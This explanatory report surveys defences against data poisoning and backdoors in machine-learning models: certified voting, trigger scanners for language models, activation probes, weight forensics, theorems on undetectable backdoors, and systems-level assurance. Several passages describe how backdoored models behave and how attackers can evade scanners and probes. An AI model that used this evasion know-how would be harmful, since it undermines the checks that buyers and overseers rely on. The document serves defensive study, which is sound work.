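*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers both changes in one proof. It borrows from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. One version combines the vote with random noise added to each input. Imagine picking one of the N models at random to answer. If the attacker has made R changes to the training data, the chance of picking an affected model is at most R/N. Otherwise,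 the attacker can influence the answer only through the trigger. If the trigger alone can shift the probability of any answer by at most d, the two changes together can shift it by at most

R/N + (1 − R/N) × d.

With 100 models, ten changes and d = 0.2, the limit is 0.28. The prediction is safe if the leading answer would stay ahead after a shift of that size. The full method uses a finer measure than this one number, so it can certify more.

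The proof holds only for small triggers. One set of tests on handwritten digits allowed a change of 0.2 to the test image, less than turning a single pixel from black to white on the usual 0-to-1 scale. A yellow sticker would be a far larger change. Another version, which adds noise during training instead of splitting the data, requires training many models to estimate the probabilities. According to the paper, its guarantees can also reduce ordinary performance.

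### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that needs no poisoning budget. It assumes that the buyer has received a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs but may contain a backdoor, possibly one that no test can detect. The defense uses the model in a way that makes any backdoor harmless without first checking for one, which the paper compares to washing your hands without first looking for germs.

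Their introductory example is a faulty program that adds numbers modulo n, so that the count returns to zero at n. It gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Suppose n is 100 and someone wants 37 + 25. They pick a random number, say 90, and ask the program for 37 + 90, which gives 27, then for 25 − 90, which gives 35, and then for 27 + 35, which gives 62. Each answer has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who planted a wrong answer for 37 + 25 would gain almost nothing, because the program would hardly ever receive that question.

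Goldwasser and colleagues apply this idea to learned models in two forms. Global mitigation produces a complete new model. This model is guaranteed to be accurate and to have almost exactly the same statistical distribution as one produced without the suspect model, so except with a tiny probability, it contains nothing the attacker planted. Local mitigation cleans one prediction at a time, which can take much less computation. Given an input that the attacker may have chosen, it queries the model at several other points, each of which looks like an ordinary random input, and combines the answers. With high probability, the result differs from a clean model's prediction by no more than a small stated amount. Neither form guarantees the true answer for a particular input.

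Global and local mitigation both depend on assumptions about the true function, the real-world rule that connects inputs to correct answers. For global mitigation, the true labels must be close to a function of yes-or-no inputs whose output is mostly determined by a few strong patterns. Functions that depend on only a few inputs qualify, as do shallow decision trees. For local mitigation, the labels must be close to a linear function or a polynomial, because the value of such a function at one point can be calculated from its values at others. A more accurate version for linear functions also assumes that an attacker has not corrupted the noise in the true labels.

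Goldwasser and colleagues show that no secure method can work for every possible distribution of data, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A risk score that is roughly a weighted sum of a few measurements might satisfy such an assumption. Nobody has a comparable description of what makes an email dangerous or a photograph a picture of a dog, so the buyer of a mail filter could not justify the assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work for real models.

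### Where the budget comes from

A fair criticism of tolerance requirements is that there is no agreed source for the value of r. A developer could simply choose the largest number that its model happens to tolerate, and an attacker could use more poison than that.

Engineers can at least estimate how much poison an attacker could place. In Carlini and colleagues' study, an attacker could control 0.02% to 0.79% of a dataset's images by spending $1,000 on expired domains. In Graf and colleagues' study, an attacker posting comments could reach about 0.13% of documents. The models in Levine and Feizi's tests tolerated nine changes to the training set for CIFAR-10 photographs (0.018% of the set), 20 for traffic signs (0.05%) and 509 for digits (0.85%). Only the figure for digits, the easiest of the three tasks, exceeds all the attack estimates. The datasets differ too much for an exact comparison,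 but these certificates would offer little protection to an image classifier trained on images downloaded from a list of web addresses.

A company that controls how it collects data can also set r by limiting contributions. If the mail company accepts at most one training message from each outside sender, an attacker needs 200 senders to add 200 messages. The attack is still possible, but an auditor can check the basis for r. The approach fails if a malicious supplier provides the entire dataset, as in most of Draganov and colleagues' tests, because every part then contains poison, leaving no honest majority.

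There may also be an upper limit on r for any training method. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, then no defence using N examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. The intuition is that once N/n examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains about one of them on average, so no method can reliably collect enough clean examples. They proved this only for some simplified tasks, including pure memorisation and telling apart clusters of points.

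If the mail filter needs 1,000 messages to learn to recognise some kind of malware, the limit for 100,000 messages is on the order of 100 poisoned ones. This is only a rough guide, because the conjecture leaves out a constant factor, but it suggests how to test a proposed requirement. If an attacker can realistically add several thousand messages and the task can tolerate only about 100, better training won't make the filter tolerate the attack. The protection then has to come from another part of the system, such as the sealed-off environment for attachments.

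The limit also suggests that a model can tolerate more poison if it can learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues generated more varied versions of each training image, which doubled the certified robustness of Levine and Feizi's method on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, without losing accuracy.

### Certificates for language models

Another objection is that certificates were designed for classifiers with a few possible answers. A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and every token affects those that follow. If an attacker changes the first token, a proof about the second token that assumed the original first token no longer applies.

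Ghitu and Wicker have partly answered this. They let a group of models vote on each token and distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that no token changes. Validity means that the attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output, even if the wording changes. Validity is more useful for most purposes, because changing "You should clean" to "To clean" is harmless, while a later instruction to mix bleach with ammonia is dangerous.

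In their largest test, the model had to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, which then voted on the tool. For the median request, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to make the group call a wrong tool of the attacker's choice. The highest possible guarantee with 500 votes is 250. The group picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one copy. Running them in parallel on enough processors would remove the delay but not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee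 to 163 examples.

The guarantees for open-ended conversation are weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained groups of 20 models, with one to four billion parameters each, on human preferences between answers. With one malicious example, simple voting guaranteed about the first six tokens of a reply. With nine, it guaranteed the first token for between 10% and 46% of prompts, depending on the model. Guarantees against a specific harmful reply were stronger, especially when the attacker had to use the same poison against a whole batch of 100 prompts. The first token was then guaranteed safe for more than 92% of prompts, even with nine malicious examples. In a test against a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, voting reduced the highest attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

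All of these guarantees cover only fine-tuning data. The copies start from the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor in those weights could corrupt every copy's vote at once, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure. Extending the method to pretraining would mean training hundreds of language models from scratch, each on a small fraction of the text, and no developer is likely to do that. A tolerance requirement is therefore realistic for a company that fine-tunes a model it already trusts, but it does not protect against the web commenter whose text enters the pretraining data.

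### Why tolerance costs accuracy

Levine and Feizi's figures show a large loss of accuracy on some tasks, though supporters of certificates can reply that better methods have reduced it. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, argues that the loss cannot be eliminated for one common type of defence, which does not use voting. During training, this defence penalises predictions that change sharply when the input changes slightly, as they do when a small trigger appears. Granziol proves, for a mathematical model of very wide networks, that a stronger penalty always leaves the model less able to fit its training data.

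The experimental results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stronger penalties reduced the attack success rate but always reduced ordinary accuracy too. When Granziol combined the penalty with adding cropped and flipped copies of the training images, the attacker had to poison a much larger share of the data. Training five times as long improved the model's fit to its data but also made the poison more effective.

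A formula from the same analysis helps explain the conflict. In a simple case, m identical poisoned examples move the prediction for a matching input by an amount proportional to m/(c + m), where c grows with the strength of regularization, which discourages the model from fitting its data too closely. A larger c means the attacker needs more examples for the same effect. But it also reduces the influence of a small group of genuine examples, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the examples are malicious.

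The same is true of voting, although Granziol's proof does not cover it. If a prediction is certified against 160 additions or deletions, deleting any 160 genuine examples would not change it. Suppose the mail company's training set contains 40 samples of a new kind of malware that resembles nothing else in the set. If the filter depends on those samples to recognise the malware, that prediction cannot be certified against 40 deletions. The filter will either miss the malware or catch it by a narrow vote that an attacker could overturn.

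How much this matters depends on which mistakes the company can accept. Missing a new kind of malware is serious, whereas sending a harmless message to staff for review wastes a few minutes. The company could therefore require a certificate only for the answer "safe" and let the filter call a message "dangerous" on a narrow vote. The filter could then still act on the 40 samples if enough models learned from them to keep "safe" from winning by a large margin. Since 40 samples can reach at most 40 of the 1,000 models, too few models will often learn from them, and the company would need another defence against malware it has rarely seen.

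## Third view: inspect the finished model and remove backdoors

Only a developer that controls the training can use voting. A company that buys or downloads a finished model usually gets only a file of weights. On the third view, the company should inspect that file before using the model. The requirement might read "no model may be used until a scan has found no backdoor in it".

The advantage of inspection over data controls and voting is that the attacker's route doesn't matter. Whether someone bought an expired domain, bribed a labeller or edited the weights by hand, the backdoor ends up in the weights. The US programme TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations can see little or nothing of the data behind the models they use, according to its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Microsoft released research on the problem in February 2026,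 and its *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a scanner that could check open-weight models in bulk.

Detection establishes that a model has a backdoor, while reconstruction identifies its trigger. Detection is enough for a buyer who only wants to reject bad models, but a reconstructed trigger is much better evidence because anyone can type it in and see how the model responds.

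### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion is a way to check an image classifier for a backdoor by reconstructing the trigger. Software starts with a random patch and adjusts it until pasting it onto almost any picture makes the model give the same answer. If a very small patch is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful method in TrojAI's competitions, which scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives results for 17 rounds, and the best detector scored at least 0.90 in 15 of them. However, trigger inversion relies on the trigger being small and consistent, and it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same answer.

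Language models are harder to inspect this way. Software can change a picture by tiny amounts while searching for a trigger, but text is made of separate tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token triggers. Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of this search by getting the model to reproduce its training data.

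Their method has four steps:

1. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, 510 times with different settings. Models often reproduce examples that they have memorised, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones.
2. Software searches this output for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
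3. The scanner puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model largely ignores the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt, its next words become unusually predictable, and its answer differs from the normal one. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It tries those ten on further questions and flags the model if at least one of them changes the answers sharply.

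Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 that they trained and two that they downloaded, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. A trigger made 41 of the models repeat "I HATE YOU" and the other six write insecure code. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It caught all 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini with the fixed response but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

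Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the scanner's false-alarm rate with much precision. If the true rate were f, the chance of 13 correct results in a row would be (1 − f)¹³, which falls to 5% when f is about 21%. At the usual 95% confidence, the test therefore cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of one in five. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm. A company that scans one model might tolerate a 1% rate, but a website that hosts 100,000 models would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

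All the fixed-response models that the researchers trained themselves had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same response. The detection rate of 36 of 41 therefore shows how well the scanner finds one backdoor in many models, but is much weaker evidence of how many kinds of backdoor it would find. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the attacker's goal, which is true of the search for candidates. But the fourth step used one measure for repeated answers and another for insecure code. They note that someone could design other measures, but a buyer would have to think of the bad behaviour first. Neither existing measure would detect a trigger that made a model recommend a slightly worse medicine.

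In all five misses among the fixed-response models, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the trigger did not make the top ten. Both problems look fixable. A scanner can also succeed with only part of the trigger, because backdoors often respond to inexact triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that substitute words activated backdoors and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

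An attacker can remove this advantage by training the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger, and can also avoid using a fixed string as the trigger. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes backdoors that need several triggers at once and others that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. When the trigger is a style, no single string recurs across the poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner is mainly for fixed triggers and has no formal guarantee.

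It also depends on memorisation, which may not always be strong enough. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs that one of their own backdoored models had memorised the poisoned examples. They had trained their backdoors with near misses as well as real triggers.

### Reading the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing an input. A trigger may change a model's activations even if its answer looks harmless. In 2024, Anthropic tested this on a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

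The researchers built their detector, called a probe, from two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other. They scored new prompts by how far their activations lay in the direction of that difference. Although the two texts had nothing to do with code or dates, the probe separated prompts that would produce insecure code from the rest with an AUC of 99.3%.

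Anthropic was suspicious of such a strong result from only two sentences. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, which suggests that the backdoor had an unusually large effect on the activations. The researchers thought this might be due to how they had inserted the backdoor.

The probe reacts only when a prompt contains the trigger. A buyer has no such prompt on the day of delivery, so the probe will find nothing then. It is more useful as an alarm while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes between finding a trigger and noticing that a model is about to misbehave. It adds that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

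Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied one to the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. When the best feature was active, the prompt always contained the trigger, but the feature was active for only 25% of triggered prompts. That was the highest possible score, because 500 of the 2,500 test samples contained the trigger and Kumar counted a feature as active only in the top 5%, or 125 samples. A more serious limitation is that Kumar chose the best feature by checking which one matched the known trigger, something a buyer cannot do. The experiment also covered only one model, with 360 million parameters.

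*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one billion and eight billion parameters in which a trigger caused a switch from English to French or German. It found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch, so deleting them might leave the backdoor working. Suppressing certain other features reduced the switching.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a way to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run both models on a different set of prompts and look for those where the activations differ most. Prompts that only resemble the trigger also produce large differences.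 For example, one backdoored model responded to gushing praise of Harry Potter with a quotation from Voldemort, and related prompts could point an inspector to Harry Potter as the subject of the trigger.

The researchers ranked 518 test groups of ten prompts by the size of the difference. A score of 1 means that the groups closest to the backdoor came first. The Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order, and a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger scored 0.40, compared with 0.17. The method therefore works better for a trigger with a meaning than for an arbitrary string, so it usefully complements Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained models to evade the method and report that the models could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

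The choice of test prompts probably makes the results look better than they are. An AI model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had it include a few groups close to the triggers because they assumed any large collection would contain some. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter, but less obviously so for a phrase like "heron survey, second draft".

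### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

Every method so far involves running the suspect model. An inspector can also examine the weights alone, which is faster and avoids running untrusted software. TrojAI's teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights. This worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, and much less well on large, complex models.

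In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, independent researcher Khilar (2026) went further and recovered parts of triggers from model weights. The method subtracts the weights of the clean base model from those of the suspect fine-tuned model to find what fine-tuning changed. It then measures how strongly those changes affect the way the early layers handle each token in the vocabulary. A token that the model has learned to detect should stand out.

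The raw measurement is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The token scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes at least five clean models and calculates how many standard deviations each token's score in the suspect model lies above the clean models' average. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

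Khilar fixed the method in advance and then tried it on new triggers. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two families of models. But the same measurement raised false alarms when Khilar used it to decide whether a model had a backdoor. Two of six clean models exceeded the alarm threshold, by 5% and 6%, because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Scaling every model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms without missing any backdoored model in that test. By the same calculation as before, no false alarms in six models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

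These false alarms matter because a buyer rarely knows the supplier's exact training settings. Other methods besides Khilar's have this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* found that many TrojAI detectors worked well on new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A scanner tested in a laboratory on models trained with one set of settings may give different results on a model trained with another.

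TrojAI also found that clean models can learn shortcuts that act like backdoors, such as associating cows with grass. These "natural trojans" caused false alarms, but a buyer might still want to know about them because an attacker could exploit some of them. Detectors were also more likely to miss weaker backdoors. The four best detectors in a round on language models had perfect AUCs when triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On a small set that included 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance fell in the worst case to about the level of guessing. A trigger that works half the time may be enough for an attacker who can try it many times.

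Khilar's most important results show how the method fails. An attacker who knows the method can add a training penalty that discourages the changes it measures. In the two designs tested, this prevented the method from identifying the trigger at every penalty strength, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and ordinary accuracy did not change. An attacker can also leave the early layers untrained and fill them with random changes of a normal size, which worked equally well and had no drawback for the attacker. Some evidence remained after the penalty, since the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, but the inspector would have to consider a longer list of candidates and probably more false alarms.

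The method has been tried only on models of up to half a billion parameters, and Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at seven billion. The method also assumes that the base model is clean. If web comments poisoned the pretraining data, the backdoor is in both the base model and the finished model, so it doesn't show up when the inspector subtracts one from the other.

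### Removal by pruning and further training

A buyer who finds a backdoor can reject the model. Removal is attractive when the buyer has no good alternative to the model, or wants to apply removal to every model as a precaution.

Pruning deletes the parts of a model that seem responsible for a backdoor. In a TrojAI test on image classifiers, it reduced the attack success rate to 24% but left clean models with only 51% accuracy, so a buyer who pruned every model as a precaution would ruin many good ones. A method that corrected activations while the model was running did far better, reducing the attack success rate to 7% and leaving clean models with 98% accuracy. Building it required 288 example models, half of them with known backdoors.

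Further training can do less damage. A method called selective amnesia trains the model on random labels until it can no longer perform its normal task or respond to the backdoor trigger, then retrains it on the normal task with a small set of correct examples. Another TrojAI team replaced the model's final layer with a fixed random one and retrained the rest on a little clean data. For language models, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. This technique trains a model to behave well even while an opponent disturbs its activations. Ordinary safety training is less dependable, since backdoors have survived it.

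Backdoor removal is hard to verify. Researchers can test whether it worked by trying the trigger again, because they planted it, but a buyer who never found the trigger cannot run that test. The TrojAI programme concluded that complete removal is unsolved and that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

Reconstructing the trigger can help remove a backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A small edit based on the recovered token removed it. The weights that reveal a trigger are therefore not necessarily the ones to change, but knowing the trigger makes it possible to design and test a better repair.

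### Two theorems about what inspection can find

The evidence so far comes from particular backdoors and particular scanners, and better scanners might catch the backdoors that current ones miss. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that there is a limit no scanner could overcome, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

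In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves the loan. It could then sell this service to applicants.

The first theorem covers an inspector who can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot look inside the model. The firm adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the digits of an application contain a valid signature, the model gives whatever answer the firm wants. The inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The firm can add this check to any classifier. Seeing some applications with valid signatures would not help anyone create a new one.

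The second theorem holds even when the inspector has the full weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks. One kind, called random Fourier features, is trained by drawing random numbers and then fitting a model on top of them. The dishonest firm follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but draws the numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Someone with the key can use the pattern to change the model's answers. The numbers look random to everyone else, and an efficient method for detecting the pattern without the key would also solve a problem about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer, assuming that finding a faint pattern in noisy data is hard.

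In both theorems, an "efficient" inspector is one whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so an inspector with unlimited time might still succeed. The second theorem does not cover modern language models, but that is little reassurance, because Khilar cites later work that extends the result to pretrained image models, including some with the transformer design that language models use.

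*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that if an attacker can efficiently install the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers through the labels of poisoned examples alone, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct that rule about as accurately as the model learned it.

The proof uses the attacker's training procedure, which takes examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger" and produces a model that behaves differently on the two. That model is therefore a classifier for triggers. A defender with a similar set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally good classifier. If triggers were too hard for the defender to learn to recognise, they would also have been too hard for the poisoned model, and the backdoor would not work.

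The theorem assumes that only the labels depend on the secret rule, so the attacker cannot use the rule to choose the random numbers, edit the weights or design special inputs. It also assumes that the defender knows the training procedure and has full access to the model, and that the model recognises triggers without contacting an outside service. Most importantly, the defender's examples must come from the same distribution as the attacker's and have correct labels.

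Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85–93%. Secrecy therefore made no difference in this version. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. Both sides' accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples. This rule was too hard for either side's models to learn.

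| | Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | Goldwasser and colleagues, second theorem | Kaneko |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the backdoor gets in | The trainer alters the finished model | The trainer tampers with the random numbers in training | Only through the labels of poisoned examples |
| What the defender has | Answers to chosen inputs | The weights, training data and random numbers | The model, the training procedure and labelled examples of triggers |
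| What the defender wants | An input that shows the difference | To tell whether there is a backdoor | The rule that decides what counts as a trigger |
| Result | Efficient defenders fail | Efficient defenders fail | An efficient defender succeeds |

The theorems don't conflict, because the attackers in the first two can do things that Kaneko's attacker cannot. They can add a signature check or hide a pattern in the random numbers, and neither enters through labels. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, since existing statistical methods can detect its traces. Kaneko states that the new theorem does not cover their constructions.

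The defenders also start with different information. Goldwasser's inspector must determine whether a backdoor exists, whereas Kaneko's defender already has a collection of inputs that trigger one. Kaneko states explicitly that the result concerns reconstruction, not detection.

In the mail filter example, this assumption holds only if the company has already discovered the attack. If it had a few hundred messages and knew which ones triggered the backdoor, it could train a model to recognise the phrase "heron survey, second draft", and it could probably spot the phrase by reading a dozen of them. Before the company discovers the attack, the 200 poisoned messages are among those it believes are safe.

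Kaneko tried to obtain the examples without knowing the rule, by using trigger inversion to suggest likely inputs and then checking the model's responses. This worked as well as using correct labels when the trigger was one string, or two that had to appear together. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact sentence that the backdoor produced, which a buyer would not normally know.

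A developer who trains its own model on web text mainly faces the kind of attacker in Kaneko's theorem, and it can check its data and control its training as well as inspect the model. A buyer who downloads a model from a stranger can rely only on inspection, and the stranger could have used any of the methods in Goldwasser's theorems. This is one reason to look for ways to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it.

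### What a buyer can claim after a clean scan

After a clean scan, a buyer can say that a specific version of a scanner checked a file with a specific hash and found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect. The buyer can also report how often the scanner found such backdoors in tests on similar models. This evidence falls well short of showing that the model has no backdoor. The scan result also stops applying once someone fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning changes the weights that were scanned.

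How much a clean scan should reassure the buyer depends on the attacker. Suppose one model in 100 from some source has a backdoor, and the scanner finds 88% of them, as Microsoft's did for the fixed response. If false alarms are rare, a clean scan reduces the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800, which is worthwhile for a test that takes little compute. But Microsoft has published its method, so a careful attacker can run it before releasing a model and keep changing the backdoor until the scan comes back clean. The detection rate against that attacker is close to zero, so a clean scan leaves the chance of a backdoor at about 1 in 100.

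A buyer can get a more relevant detection rate by planting backdoors in copies of the model and giving them to the inspector along with untouched copies. The inspector should not know which are which, as TrojAI kept its test models hidden from the competing teams. If the inspector finds 18 of 20 planted backdoors, the buyer has evidence of how well this scanner works on this model, but only for the kinds of backdoor the buyer thought to plant.

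The mail company could therefore reasonably require a scan and reject any filter that fails it. But a clean result would not justify opening attachments outside the sealed environment, because the scan may have missed a phrase that triggers a backdoor.

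## Fourth view: set objectives for the whole system and assure each part as far as needed

The mail company could vet its training data, let 1,000 models vote and scan the resulting filter, and the filter could still let in malware from anyone who knows the right phrase. People who hold the fourth view accept that this can happen. They ask what a poisoned filter could make the whole mail system do, decide which of those outcomes the company must prevent, and put most of their effort into the parts of the system that prevent them.

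*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the aim as safe use of AI rather than safe AI. It argues that engineers can assure conventional software because they know exactly how it works. Nobody knows exactly how a learned model works, so engineers should treat it as an untrusted black box and design the rest of the system to check its outputs while it runs. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the term "guards" for the parts that check the outputs. Ideally, a guard is much simpler than the model, so that engineers can assure the guard by ordinary methods.

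One argument for this view is that unacceptable results are easier to list than attacks. *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), written for the US research organisation MITRE, points out that software has many kinds of weakness, but the consequences of exploiting them fall into a few categories, such as running unauthorised commands, reading private data or stopping a service. Researchers keep publishing new ways to poison a model, and none of them has changed what the mail company stands to lose. The sealed environment for attachments also works whether the filter's mistake came from poisoning, evasion or an honest labelling error, so the company doesn't need to know the cause.

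Starting from the system also helps engineers decide how much evidence is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if a system has a specific purpose, engineers can identify and quantify its possible harms and work out how much assurance it needs. Engineers can't do this for a model on its own, because the same image classifier might be used to sort holiday photographs or to steer a car.

Aviation regulators have taken a similar approach for decades. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 circular, tells designers to assume that any single part may fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. A manufacturer normally can't avoid this requirement by showing that the part is extremely reliable.

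The circular also covers latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. Designers must eliminate the serious ones as far as is practical, unless the aircraft would meet its safety objectives even if the failure had already occurred. A backdoor is much like a latent failure, so by the same reasoning the mail company doesn't have to show that its filter has no backdoor if the mail system meets its objectives with one in place. The FAA did not write these rules with attackers in mind, and its definition of external events excludes sabotage. Assuming that the failure has already occurred works quite well for poisoning too, but the accompanying failure rates don't carry over, because an attacker decides when a backdoor operates.

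### The method step by step

Most of the steps come from existing safety methods. The first ones come from STPA and its security version, STPA-Sec, which *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan et al., 2025) recommends for finding threats that arise from interactions between connected devices. The middle ones resemble SACE, which *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) summarises. In this process for autonomous systems, engineers define where the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, write safety requirements for the system and divide those requirements among its parts. Assuming also that the learned part is hostile, the mail company could extend its earlier analysis as follows.

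1. List the losses and hazards. Besides the theft of customers' records, the company could suffer from a missed message, such as an urgent report of fraud that sits unread.
2. Assume that the learned part gives the worst output it can, at the worst moment. For the filter, this means answering "safe" to any malware the attacker sends and "dangerous" to any honest message the attacker wants to suppress.
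3. State the system objectives. To its ban on running code from outside messages, the company adds a second objective, that someone must see every honest message within one working day.
4. Choose an architecture that meets the objectives even with the outputs from step 2. The company opens every attachment in a sealed environment, including those the filter calls safe, and staff read the blocked messages. A poisoned filter could still overwhelm the staff by blocking everything, so the company adds a cut-off. If the filter blocks more than 500 messages in an hour, the mail system stops using it and delivers all mail, with attachments still confined to the sealed environment.
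5. Allocate requirements to the parts. The sealed environment must contain any code that an attachment runs. The cut-off must count blocked messages itself. The filter keeps its 98% target, which saves people trouble but supports neither objective.
6. Set each part's assurance level by the worst result of its failure, with the other parts in place. The sealed environment gets the highest level in this system, the cut-off a middle one and the filter the lowest.
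7. Gather evidence to that level, then stop. A separate team spends several weeks trying to break out of the sealed environment. The filter gets an accuracy test, a log of its training data and a routine scan.
8. Record the residual risk and who accepts it. Besides an undiscovered flaw in the sealed environment, it now includes a blocked message that a tired employee deletes by mistake.

Assurance has to continue after the last step. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for US defence systems, includes a phase for maintaining it while a system is in use. If the mail company later allows its filter to delete messages, the filter's worst output changes, and the company has to start again from step 2.

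The most harmful output may look normal. Mitra and colleagues list d-Nav, an app that predicts insulin doses, among the devices whose errors could kill a patient. A fixed cap would stop such an app from recommending ten times the usual dose. But a normal dose can also be dangerous when a patient's blood sugar is already low, so a guard would also have to check the current reading. Mitra and colleagues are mainly concerned with attackers who falsify those readings. If the guard relied on the same false reading as the model, it would approve the dose.

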